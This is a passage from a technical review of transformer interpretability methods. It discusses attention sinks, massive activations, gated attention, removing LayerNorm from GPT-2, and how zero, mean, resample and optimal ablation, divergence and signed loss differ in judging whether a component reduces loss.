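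oᵢ = [Σⱼ exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d′) vⱼ + exp(qᵢ·k′ / √d′) v′] / Z

Three GPT-2 models were each trained on about two billion tokens. One was ordinary, one had a learned sink token at the start of each text, and one had explicit attention biases. Massive activations developed in the first two but not in the third, where most attention went to the learned key k′, even in the first layer.

All three models scored 3.04 on held-out web text. The paper labels this figure perplexity, but it is almost certainly the loss, because the original GPT-2 small has a loss of 3.10 on similar text. Either way, the models predicted equally well with and without massive activations.

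Three other designs did not prevent massive activations. The first added a learned constant to each head's output. The constant alone is apparently not enough, and heads may also require a position that can absorb spare attention. The second design added such a position, but its key and value were fixed at zero, so its score was always zero and heads could not learn to raise it. The third added a learned extra entry to the queries and keys.

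Owen and colleagues tested the successful design on more data. It again reduced massive activations in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained on 50 billion tokens, but the model scored lower on HellaSwag throughout training, a drop that could not be inferred from the equal losses in the first study. In a one-billion-parameter Llama-style model trained on 100 billion tokens, the biases did not work. The table also includes a method that rescales the weights during training to control their variance.

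| Llama-style 1B model | Largest activation | Median activation | Mean accuracy, seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,416 | 0.8 | 50.3% |
| Learned key and value biases | 1,512 | 3.1 | 49.6% |
| Weight rescaling | 235 | 0.2 | 52.5% |
| Both | 158 | 0.7 | 52.0% |

In the Llama-style model with biases, attention concentrated on the extra position from layer 3 to layer 6 and then returned to the BOS token. This learned sink only partly replaced the first-token sink.

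A model may keep forming massive activations even when it has an alternative, because the training loss doesn't penalise them directly. The failure therefore doesn't show that the Llama design needs them. Weight rescaling reduced the largest activation to a sixth of its original value and accuracy rose, which suggests that the model didn't need values above 1,000.

Early tokens can also keep attracting attention in a design that allows the model to skip them. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which each query reads only 16 blocks of 128 tokens, chosen by a small learned selector. The method's GPU code has to handle a single early block that nearly every query selects. The selector learns to imitate the main attention pattern, so its preference for this block probably comes from the attention sink in that pattern.

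### Gates that switch a head off

A sink lets a head write almost nothing when it has nothing useful to add. A gate can do this directly. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply each head's output y by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token's normalised state x:

y′ = y ⊙ σ(Wx)

W is a learned matrix, and σ is the sigmoid function. If σ(Wx) is close to zero, the head writes almost nothing, wherever it attends.

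Qiu and colleagues trained models with and without the gate. The largest was a mixture-of-experts model that uses 2.5 billion of its 15 billion parameters on each token. The last column below gives the approximate difference in loss, calculated from the models' average perplexities.

| Model | Training tokens | Perplexity without gate | Perplexity with gate | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
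| 15B mixture-of-experts | 400 billion | 6.026 | 5.761 | 0.045 |
| 1.7B, 28 layers | 400 billion | 7.499 | 7.404 | 0.013 |
| 1.7B, 28 layers | 3.5 trillion | 6.180 | 6.130 | 0.008 |
| 1.7B, 48 layers | 1 trillion | 7.363 | 7.101 | 0.036 |

Averaged over layers, the share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. In one layer it fell from 83% to 4%.

Extra parameters don't explain the gated models' lower loss. In the 1.7B models, Qiu and colleagues made the MLPs narrower to compensate for the gate's parameters. In the 15B model, the gate added 201 million parameters. Using the same number for more query heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953, while a simpler gate with one value per head lowered it to 5.792 and added just 1.6 million parameters.

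The sink's disappearance accounts for at most part of the improvement, because the gate also adds a non-linear step between two linear maps and makes training more stable. At a high learning rate, the 48-layer model without a gate diverged on the trillion-token run, while the gated one reached a perplexity of 7.078. The experiment shows that a model with an explicit gate can do at least as well with almost no first-token sink, but the gate now performs the sink's function.

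### How much of the gain comes from being able to abstain?

*Abstention and Noise Filtering* (Wang, 2026) separates two things a gate might contribute. Abstention lets a head write nothing when no token is relevant, and filtering lets it weaken particular value vectors based on their content.

For abstention alone, Wang used a sink logit, a learned number b for each head that enters the denominator of the softmax:

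aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ))

Here sᵢⱼ is the attention score. The weights on real tokens now add up to less than one, and the rest goes to an extra position that has no key computed from the text and a value of exactly zero. For filtering, Wang multiplied each value vector by a gate computed from that vector. To measure what filtering contributes beyond abstention, Wang added this gate to a model that already had a sink logit.

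Wang trained GPT-2-style models of four sizes on educational web text, with three random seeds for each version. Versions with the same seed saw the same data in the same order. The table shows the ordinary model's average loss and the average reductions.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Ordinary loss | Reduction from sink logit | Further reduction from gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10M | 0.2 billion | 4.212 | 0.0185 | 0.0036 |
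| 50M | 0.95 billion | 3.540 | 0.0068 | 0.0065 |
| 124M | 1.6 billion | 3.371 | 0.0052 | 0.0054 |
| 350M | 5.8 billion | 3.029 | 0.0103 | 0.0089 |

Wang concludes that abstention provides almost all of the benefit in the smallest model and that filtering provides about half at 350 million parameters. The trend up to 124 million is reasonably clear, but the even split at 350 million is an average over three seeds with very different results. The sink logit reduced the loss by 0.0013, 0.0271 and 0.0026 in those seeds, and filtering accounts for about 90%, 11% and 81% of the combined benefit when calculated from the individual losses.

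The sink logit replaced the first-token sink in these models. At 124 million parameters, the ordinary model put 6.0% of its attention on the first position, where the value vector was 0.42 times the usual size. With a sink logit, the first position received 0.5% of the attention and its value vector was the usual size. The filtering gate alone did not remove the sink, presumably because it depends only on the value, not on the query.

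A sink logit lets heads attend to nothing, but it saves little loss because the ordinary model gets a similar effect by attending to tokens that contribute little, not only the first. The ordinary model put 46% of its attention on the quarter of tokens with the smallest value vectors, where equal attention to all tokens would give 25%. The 350-million-parameter model with a sink logit put 13% there. Its heads evidently used the sink logit, which took more than half of all attention.

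The small reductions in the table therefore measure how much better it is to give attention heads a built-in way to idle than to let the model learn its own. They don't measure the value of idling itself, because every model in the comparison could idle. Zeroing or evicting a sink in a trained model measures how much that model depends on the sink, which is why LLaMA2-13B's loss can rise by 6.9 nats per token when its first tokens leave the cache, while redesigning attention changes the loss by a hundredth of a nat.

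Wang also examined gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with a sink logit in every head. The sink logits receive 34% of attention in the layers that read the whole context and 48% in the layers that read only nearby tokens. Six layers still put 9–17% of their attention on the first position, where the value vectors are at least as large as usual. The heads in those layers may be reading a broadcast vector, which a sink logit cannot supply because its value vector is zero.

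### Changing one setting at a time in a 7B model

Sun, Canziani and colleagues ran the most systematic retraining study. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama-style model on 100 billion tokens of web text, then repeated the training with one setting changed at a time. They measured perplexity on C4, the sink rate and the largest activation.

| Change to the model or its training | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
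|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Twice as many training tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Gate on each channel, dependent on the current state | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Gate on each channel, fixed after training | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
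| Training loss counted only from position 1,024 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The largest activation varies more than 400-fold in this table with no consistent relation to model quality, and perplexity stays between 9.5 and 10.4. Removing weight decay tripled the largest activation and made the model worse, while extra normalisation cut it by a factor of seven and made the model slightly better. A model of this kind can evidently predict text just as well without very large activations.

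The sink nearly disappears when the gate depends on the current state, but not when the gate has the same value on every input. This supports the idea that sinks let a head switch off on only some inputs, which a fixed gate can't do.

Sinks also became much rarer when training counted the loss only at positions after the first 1,024. Sun, Canziani and colleagues infer that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby tokens when the context is short. In the same run the largest activation rose tenfold, so large activations can grow while sinks become rarer.

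They also describe the sink rate as a sign of healthy optimisation, because poor learning rates and similar mistakes tend to lower it. The evidence for this is mixed. They list training without learning-rate decay as a favourable setting, and it raised the sink rate to 56.8%, but perplexity also rose, to 10.7. The gated models have few sinks and normal perplexity, so a high sink rate can't be necessary for good training.

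One set of runs comes closer to making sinks hard to form without supplying a substitute. Splitting the same total attention capacity into 512 heads of dimension 8, instead of 32 heads of dimension 128, reduced the sink rate to 11.0% and raised perplexity to 10.7, an increase of about 0.06 in loss. But a head with only eight dimensions is also worse at matching queries to keys, so the drop in sinks may not be the cause of the higher loss.

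The claim that spikes and sinks can disappear without measurable harm depends on how small a change in loss these runs could detect. Near a perplexity of 10, a change of 0.1 in perplexity corresponds to 0.01 in loss. Two of the four average reductions that Wang found for the sink logit are smaller than that and would barely show up in these runs.

### Removing LayerNorm from a trained GPT-2

A model trained from scratch without a component never comes to depend on it. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* takes the harder approach of gradually removing the normalisation layers from already trained GPT-2 models while fine-tuning them.

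Replacing every LayerNorm at once with division by a fixed number broke the models beyond repair. The researchers therefore removed them one by one and fine-tuned after each removal. They first removed the normalisation before each MLP, then for the queries and keys, then for the values, and finally before the unembedding. An added penalty discouraged large differences in the size of the residual stream between positions. The process took 300 to 800 training steps.

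The table shows losses on text from the Pile, a large mixed collection. The researchers filtered out sequences with tokens that never occur in their fine-tuning data. The control is again the fine-tuned model that kept its LayerNorm.

| GPT-2 | Original | Control | Without LayerNorm | Increase over original | Increase over control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
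| Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The last column is the fairer estimate, because fine-tuning on different text raised the loss even in the model that kept LayerNorm. The comparison is still imperfect because the control lacked the penalty on uneven sizes. Longer fine-tuning did not eliminate the difference in loss.

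The paper concludes that LayerNorm can't play a substantial role in language modelling. The increases in loss are tiny compared with those caused by removing LayerNorm abruptly, but they aren't negligible by the standards of model design. GPT-2 XL has about twice as many parameters as GPT-2 Large, yet its loss on this text is only 0.06 lower.

The filtering also hides a serious failure. On the unfiltered Pile, the average loss of GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm was 130, compared with 2.4 for the original. The median loss was almost unchanged, at 1.09 compared with 1.01, so the damage came from a very small number of sequences on which the model was extremely overconfident. LayerNorm limits the size of the final vector on any input. Replacing it with a fixed divisor removes that limit, and fine-tuning can adapt the weights to familiar text without restoring the limit on other text.

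Removing LayerNorm also changed the first token's state. Its norm grows to about 3,600 in the versions of GPT-2 Medium with LayerNorm, but stayed between about 300 and 500 in those without it, much like the norms of other tokens. The added penalty encourages this, but the same change occurred in runs without the penalty. A very large vector is less useful when no later layer rescales it.

The share of heads with a first-token sink fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%, so most sinks survived without an unusually large first-token state. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that GPT-2's sink depends on the first token's positional vector, and the model can probably still use that vector to distinguish the first token.

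Average loss understates the change in other ways too. The entropy of GPT-2 Medium's predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, about 12%, so the model became more confident. The failure of its entropy neurons probably explains only part of this drop, because mean-ablating the three strongest of these neurons in the original model had a much smaller effect.

### When the function moves elsewhere

A small retraining gap can mean that the component's function was unnecessary, or that another part of the model now performs it. In the experiments above, the second explanation usually fits better. Attention moved from the first token to a phantom position, to a learned key or to small-valued tokens, and gates silenced heads instead. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers have to look inside the retrained model as well as compare losses.

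Researchers could also ablate the replacement. Suppose a model with a sink logit matches the ordinary model's loss. If removing the sink logit then raised the loss sharply, the model would still depend on being able to idle, but would do so in a different place.

A large gap in loss is harder to interpret than a small one, because a successful training run proves that a good model without the component exists, while a failed run may only mean that training didn't find it. In the LayerNorm experiments, for example, removal failed when done all at once but succeeded when done gradually. An early version without the penalty on uneven sizes worked for GPT-2 Small but not for the larger models.

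The comparison also doesn't predict the effect of editing an existing model. Sun, Canziani and colleagues' results show that a future Llama could be trained to work without massive activations, but compressing LLaMA2-7B in a way that removes its four massive activations will still break it.

### Dropout and familiar zeros

Dropout falls between ablation and retraining. During training, it randomly sets some outputs to zero, so the model learns to work both with and without them. If training drops a whole component with probability p, the expected loss it minimises is

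(1 − p) · L(θ) + p · L₋(θ)

The second term of the training objective is the loss with the component's output set to zero. The model is therefore trained with that value, so the objection that zero ablation takes it off-distribution is much weaker.

Whether dropout trains a model to do without a component depends on the kind of dropout. Ordinary dropout zeroes individual entries of a vector independently and scales up the rest. At a rate of 0.1, a massive activation that one MLP writes into one entry would be missing from one training pass in ten. But an attention head with 64 output entries would almost never lose all of them at once, so the model would get almost no training with the whole head zeroed. Dropping whole heads or layers would provide that training.

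Training with dropout also changes the model being tested, because it rewards spreading a function over several components. Suppose one component writes a constant of 2,500 and dropout removes it in a tenth of passes. The model then loses the whole constant in those passes. If ten components each write 250 instead, an average pass loses one of them and keeps 2,250, or 90% of the constant. Normalisation would remove much of the difference between 2,250 and 2,500.

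After such training, zeroing any one of the ten components might barely change the loss, even though the model depends on the constant as much as before. Zeroing all ten together would reveal this dependence, but the model would never have run that way in training, so the result would again combine the effect of removing the constant with the effect of an unfamiliar input. Redwood Research's three-module example, in which a backup takes over, raises the same problem for a component that carries information.

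Dropout can't explain the results for the models that Wang trained or for Owen and colleagues' retrained GPT-2, because none of them used it. A direct test would train the same model with and without dropout, then zero its largest activations one at a time and all together. If dropout only trains the model to handle zeroed activations, the gap in loss should shrink in both cases. If it mainly makes the model spread the constant across more activations, the gap should shrink much more when they are zeroed one at a time than when they are zeroed together.

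## Which comparison answers the question "does this component reduce loss?"

A component reduces loss only relative to some alternative. At least five alternatives are in use, each with its own test.

| Alternative to the component's output | Test | What a positive gap means |
|---|---|---|
| No output at all | Zero ablation | The model, with its other weights fixed, does worse when the component adds nothing |
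| Its usual constant | Mean ablation | The output's variation around that constant helps |
| Its output on an unrelated input | Resample ablation | The right output helps more than a typical wrong one |
| The best constant | Optimal ablation | No fixed value fully replaces the output |
| A model trained without the component | Retraining | Training did not find an equally good model without it |

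In LLaMA2-13B, massive activations reduce the loss by 7.07 compared with setting them to zero, but by almost nothing compared with setting them to their means. An engineer who wants to delete a head needs the comparison with zero, or with the mean if they will replace the head's output with its mean as a fixed bias. Someone designing a new model needs to compare against a model trained without the component.

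### The argument for the best constant

Li and Janson think the right measure of a component's importance is how much the loss rises when its output is replaced with the best constant, meaning the one that raises the loss least. They argue that any damage beyond that can't come from removing the component, because the best constant removes it too.

The argument depends on what "without the component" means. Li and Janson take it to mean that the model receives a value with no information about the input. A component with a constant output already provides such a value in the intact model, so there is no information to remove. Someone who takes "without" to mean that the component adds nothing to the residual stream can accept their proof but reject their measure.

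### Does the choice of ablation define the task?

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* argues that no single comparison is correct and concludes, "The ablation partly determines the task." Its clearest evidence comes from a tiny transformer that researchers compiled from a program instead of training, so they knew what every part did. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are the letter x. One attention head reads the input directly but uses only the token positions, which are the same for every input.

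Resampling that connection changes nothing, while zeroing it destroys the positional information. Earlier researchers defined the correct circuit as the connections the model needs under zero ablation, but searched for it with three algorithms based on resampling, all of which appeared to miss part of it. When the paper also used resampling to define the correct circuit, and had every algorithm ablate individual connections, all three recovered it perfectly.

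The positional signal resembles a housekeeping component because it is constant across inputs and the model depends on it. It belongs in the circuit only if working out positions is part of the task.

The paper applies the same reasoning to how GPT-2 completes sentences with a name. It recommends zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that predicts that a name comes next, and mean ablation if the circuit only has to predict which name.

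"Mean ablation" is undefined until the researcher specifies which data to average over. A mean over ordinary web text would also remove most of the signal that a name comes next, because most positions in web text don't call for one, but that mean still isn't equivalent to zero.

| Replacement | Which name comes next | That a name comes next | Constants common to all text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over prompts with other names | removed | kept | kept |
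| Mean over web text | removed | mostly removed | kept |
| Zero | removed | removed | removed |

Housekeeping components mostly supply the constants in the last column. Comparing zero ablation with a web-text mean therefore tests for these components more directly than comparing it with a mean over name prompts, as long as position zero has its own mean.

Some disagreements between ablations don't reflect different tasks, however. The same paper reports that the name circuit's score rose steadily as more prompts went into the mean. The score also changed when the researchers computed a percentage for each prompt before averaging, instead of averaging first. A mean over a few prompts and a mean over a hundred estimate the same quantity, so the difference is estimation error. Erratic behaviour that zero ablation causes in later layers is also hard to count as part of a task.

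### Zeroing as a test of complete removal

*Thinking Sparks!* defends zero ablation for the narrower purpose of measuring how a model's scores change when a whole group of attention heads stops contributing. It treats a large drop under complete removal only as evidence that the model needs the heads, and doesn't claim that the drop accurately measures their normal effect.

This defence is reasonable, and it fits housekeeping components well because their average output may be all they contribute. The paper's two reasons for avoiding mean ablation are less convincing. The first is that a reference set for open-ended mathematics is hard to build, which is true but doesn't make zero a suitable replacement for the mean.

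The second reason is the pilot test in which mean ablation barely distinguished between the groups of heads. Ablating five heads linked to reasoning reduced the score on competition problems from about 60 to about 50, and so did ablating five heads from the original model's circuit. But nobody knew beforehand whether the groups differed in importance, and they may have been about equally important. A random group of five heads would have been a useful control.

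The paper's zero ablations are also hard to interpret. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, zeroing a group of heads from a circuit for trivia questions reduced the scores on all four mathematics and science benchmarks to zero. These heads might supply a constant that the model needs for any text, or carry information that it uses on many tasks, or zeroing them might cause abnormal activity in later layers. If replacing the heads' outputs with their means restored the scores, that would be evidence against the second explanation.

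In the seven-billion-parameter version, zeroing the reasoning heads raised the score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 40.0% to 53.3%. This is a difference of only four problems out of 30, so it is weak evidence that the heads were harmful.

### Copying from a contrasting prompt

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise against replacing activations with zeros or means in most situations. They prefer to use activations from a counterfactual prompt that differs in one respect, such as running the model on "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and inserting an activation from "Joe Biden is the leader of". This would reveal components that distinguish the two leaders, but not those that only indicate that the answer is a country.

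They consider the mean the slightly more principled of the two simpler baselines because zero has no special meaning for an activation. That is right about later layers, which may not treat zero as neutral, but zero is the only value that adds nothing to the residual stream's sum.

Copying activations from a contrasting prompt works well for tracing particular information because it leaves everything else unchanged, but this also makes it a poor test of housekeeping components. The prompts about Merkel and Biden should produce nearly the same massive activations on the first token, so copying them from one run to the other would barely change the model's computation.

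Mean ablation can introduce an unfamiliar value, because a component may never produce its mean output. *Beyond Importance* therefore overstates the case when it goes further than Heimersheim and Nanda and claims that mean ablation avoids the resulting disruption by construction.

### Why divergence can't show that a component is harmful

The reference for the loss affects the verdict as much as the replacement value does. Let ρ be the true distribution of the next token, M the intact model's prediction and M̃ the ablated model's prediction. If D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, the two kinds of gap are

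gap against true labels = average of D(ρ ‖ M̃) − D(ρ ‖ M)

gap against the intact model = average of D(M ‖ M̃)

The change in loss on true labels when a component is ablated shows whether the component reduces loss, because the change is negative if the component was making the model worse. The ablated model's divergence from the intact model can't be negative, so its sign doesn't distinguish a harmful component from a useful one.

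Suppose two tokens are possible, with true probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The intact model assigns them 0.9 and 0.1, and ablating a component changes these to 0.8 and 0.2. The expected loss against true labels falls from 0.765 to 0.639, so the component was raising the loss by about 0.13. The divergence from the intact model is 0.037, which looks like slight damage.

Li and Janson have good reasons to use divergence. It gives a precise estimate from fewer examples, because the intact model provides a whole distribution at each position, while the text provides only one next token. Also, a mechanism may reduce a model's accuracy on one task but improve it on others. Removing that mechanism would improve the score on the first task, but an account of how the model behaves should still include it. Heimersheim and Nanda raise the similar problem that a circuit can seem complete when it leaves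 out both the heads that work against the correct answer and some of the helpful ones.

These reasons support using divergence to explain a model's behaviour, but not to measure whether a component reduces loss. The two gaps are equal if the intact model's predictions match the true distribution, but Li and Janson acknowledge that this may be an unreasonable assumption. Larger models have a cross-entropy more than 1 nat lower than GPT-2's, so GPT-2's predictions must be at least that far from the true distribution on average.

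They suggest estimating the true distribution with a larger model's predictions. Replacing ρ with those predictions in the first formula would keep much of the precision and still allow negative gaps, but would also count the larger model's mistakes as correct.

### Absolute changes hide the direction

Stolfo and colleagues use true labels to measure a neuron's total effect, but they average absolute changes in loss, which discards the sign. Although this suits their question of how much of the effect passes through normalisation, it can't show whether the neuron reduces loss.

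A neuron that hedges, such as neuron 2378 in GPT-2 Small, raises loss slightly on correct predictions and lowers it substantially on confident mistakes. Its average benefit depends on the relative frequency of these two cases.

In the earlier example, an entropy neuron writes 10 and the top-ranked token leads its only rival by 2 logits. Zeroing the neuron lowers the loss by 0.07 if the top-ranked token is correct and raises it by 0.76 if the rival is correct. The table shows the average change in loss at different levels of accuracy.

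| Top-ranked token is correct | Signed change in loss | Absolute change in loss | Divergence from intact model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | +0.096 | 0.207 | 0.029 |
| 88% of the time | +0.029 | 0.152 | 0.029 |
| 95% of the time | −0.028 | 0.104 | 0.029 |

The neuron reduces the average loss only if the top-ranked token is correct less than about 92% of the time. Above that level, the model would predict better without the neuron, but the absolute change in loss remains large. The divergence doesn't vary with how often the top-ranked token is correct, because it doesn't depend on which token came next.

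Stolfo and colleagues say they have shown that these neurons improve the model's performance. Their scores can't establish this because they are absolute values, which don't distinguish increases in loss from decreases. Their plot of individual tokens keeps the sign and supports the hedging account, but it would take the average signed change to show whether the neurons' rare large reductions in loss outweigh their frequent small increases.

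The logit difference, another common score, can give the opposite answer to the loss. It is the correct token's logit minus an incorrect token's logit. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend trying several measures and trusting the logit difference most when they disagree. In the 88% row, zeroing the neuron raises the average logit difference from 1.52 to 2.15, which makes the neuron look harmful although it lowers the loss. The average gives equal weight to equal changes in the correct token's lead and its deficit, while the loss penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. The logit difference is still useful for tracing which answer a component supports.

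### Would slightly more of the component lower the loss?

Ablation removes a component's output in one step. The effect of making the output slightly larger is a separate question, and under idealised training it can be derived from the weights. The derivation is original to this reference and has not been published elsewhere.

Let W be the component's output weights, and multiply them by a factor s while holding all other weights fixed. Leaving aside any output bias, s = 1 gives the trained model and s = 0 gives zero ablation. Let L(s) be the training loss against true labels. If training also penalises large weights with an L2 penalty of strength k, the part of its objective that depends on s is

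J(s) = L(s) + (k/2) s² ‖W‖²

At a stationary point of training, a small change in s has no first-order effect on J. Setting the derivative at s = 1 to zero gives

L′(1) = −k ‖W‖²

The slope is negative for any non-zero W, so making the component's output slightly larger would lower the loss. For example, if k is 0.001 and ‖W‖² is 20, the slope is −0.02. Making the output 1% larger would lower the loss by about 0.0002, but the penalty would rise by the same amount, so training doesn't make the change.

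This is a more exact version of the argument that entropy neurons must matter because they keep large weights despite the penalty. It supports only a claim about small changes. It also gives the same sign for every component with non-zero penalised weights, so it can't distinguish useful components from useless ones.

The result is exact only for an L2 penalty at convergence. AdamW, a common training method for language models, shrinks the weights separately from the gradient step and divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of its size, √vᵢ. If each weight wᵢ settles where these two effects balance, its gradient is roughly −λ√vᵢ wᵢ, where λ is the strength of the decay. The slope is then

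L′(1) ≈ −λ Σᵢ √vᵢ wᵢ²

This is still negative, but no longer proportional to the squared norm of W. In real training, noise and stopping before convergence could even change the sign for a particular component.

The slope also combines the two parts of the output that mean ablation separates. Multiplying the weights by s enlarges both the constant m and the variation d(x), so a negative slope doesn't show which of them is useful.

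The slope also doesn't predict the effect of full removal. The loss could be 3.00 with the component removed (s = 0), 3.05 at half strength (s = 0.5) and 3.02 at full strength (s = 1), and still be falling at s = 1. Scaling the component up slightly would then reduce the loss, but removing it would reduce the loss more. For massive activations, the slope understates the harm of removal. Making them 1% larger barely changes the normalised vector, but removing them breaks LLaMA2.

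*Thinking Sparks!* gives an example of how hard it can be to predict the effects of large changes. The researchers multiplied the outputs of a group of attention heads in a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 1.3 and, separately, by 0.5. The score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 56 to 60 with the larger outputs and to 63 with the smaller ones. A single slope at s = 1 could not predict a rise in both directions. On the 2024 AIME, the score fell in both cases, from 13.3 to 3.3 when the outputs were halved. These are benchmark scores, not training losses, and some of the changes may be noise.

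### Reading zero and mean ablation together

Zero and mean ablation are most informative when used together. Both should use the same texts and measure the signed change in loss against true labels, and the mean should be computed separately for position zero. The size of an effect is best judged against the effects of ablating random components of the same kind.

| Zero gap | Mean gap | What the pair suggests | Further test |
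|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | The model needs the output's variation, or both replacements are misleading | Optimal ablation |
| Large | Small | The model needs the constant, or reacts badly to zero | Intermediate values, and holding later neurons within their normal range |
| Small | Large | The mean is a worse replacement than zero | The component's most common value, and a mean over better-matched text |
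| Small | Small | The component is idle on these texts, has a backup, or helps and harms in equal measure | Joint ablation, other kinds of text, and losses on individual tokens |

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports large gaps for both zero and mean ablation, though in benchmark performance rather than loss. Ablating the five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for school mathematics reduced performance on GSM8K by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means, while zeroing five random heads reduced it by 6.0%. Most of the damage therefore occurs even when the heads' mean output is kept. Optimal ablation, which uses the best constant instead of the mean, would show how much of this damage comes from the mean being a poor substitute. If the best constant restored performance, the heads' variation would matter less than the mean gap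 suggests.

LLaMA2's massive activations are the clearest case of a large zero gap and a small mean gap. Replacing them with a series of values between the mean and zero would show where the damage begins. If the damage appeared only close to zero, the model would need a large constant, but not one of exactly the mean's size. Keeping later neurons within their usual range would help show how much of the damage comes from their abnormal activity. Optimal ablation wouldn't help because it can restore the constant.

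A small zero gap with a large mean gap contradicts the quadratic estimate, which suggests that the model's response isn't smooth or that the reference data are wrong. For example, a neuron that outputs 0 on 90% of tokens and 10 on the rest has a mean of 1, which it never outputs, while 0 is its usual output.

Pochinkov and colleagues found a hint of this when they ablated a random 90% of Mistral 7B's attention neurons. The loss rose from 1.89 to 6.87 when they replaced each neuron's activation with its mean, to 6.75 with zero and to 6.45 with its most common value. However, the advantage of zeros over means was about as large as the variation between random selections, and both methods more than tripled the loss.

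Two small gaps are the easiest result to misread as proof that a component does nothing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tested whether ablating heads one at a time could identify the backup heads in GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.753 with means and 0.691 with resampled values. Ranking heads by their effect when the main heads were also ablated scored between 0.941 and 0.974, regardless of the replacement. Changing the replacement improved detection much less than also ablating the main heads did.
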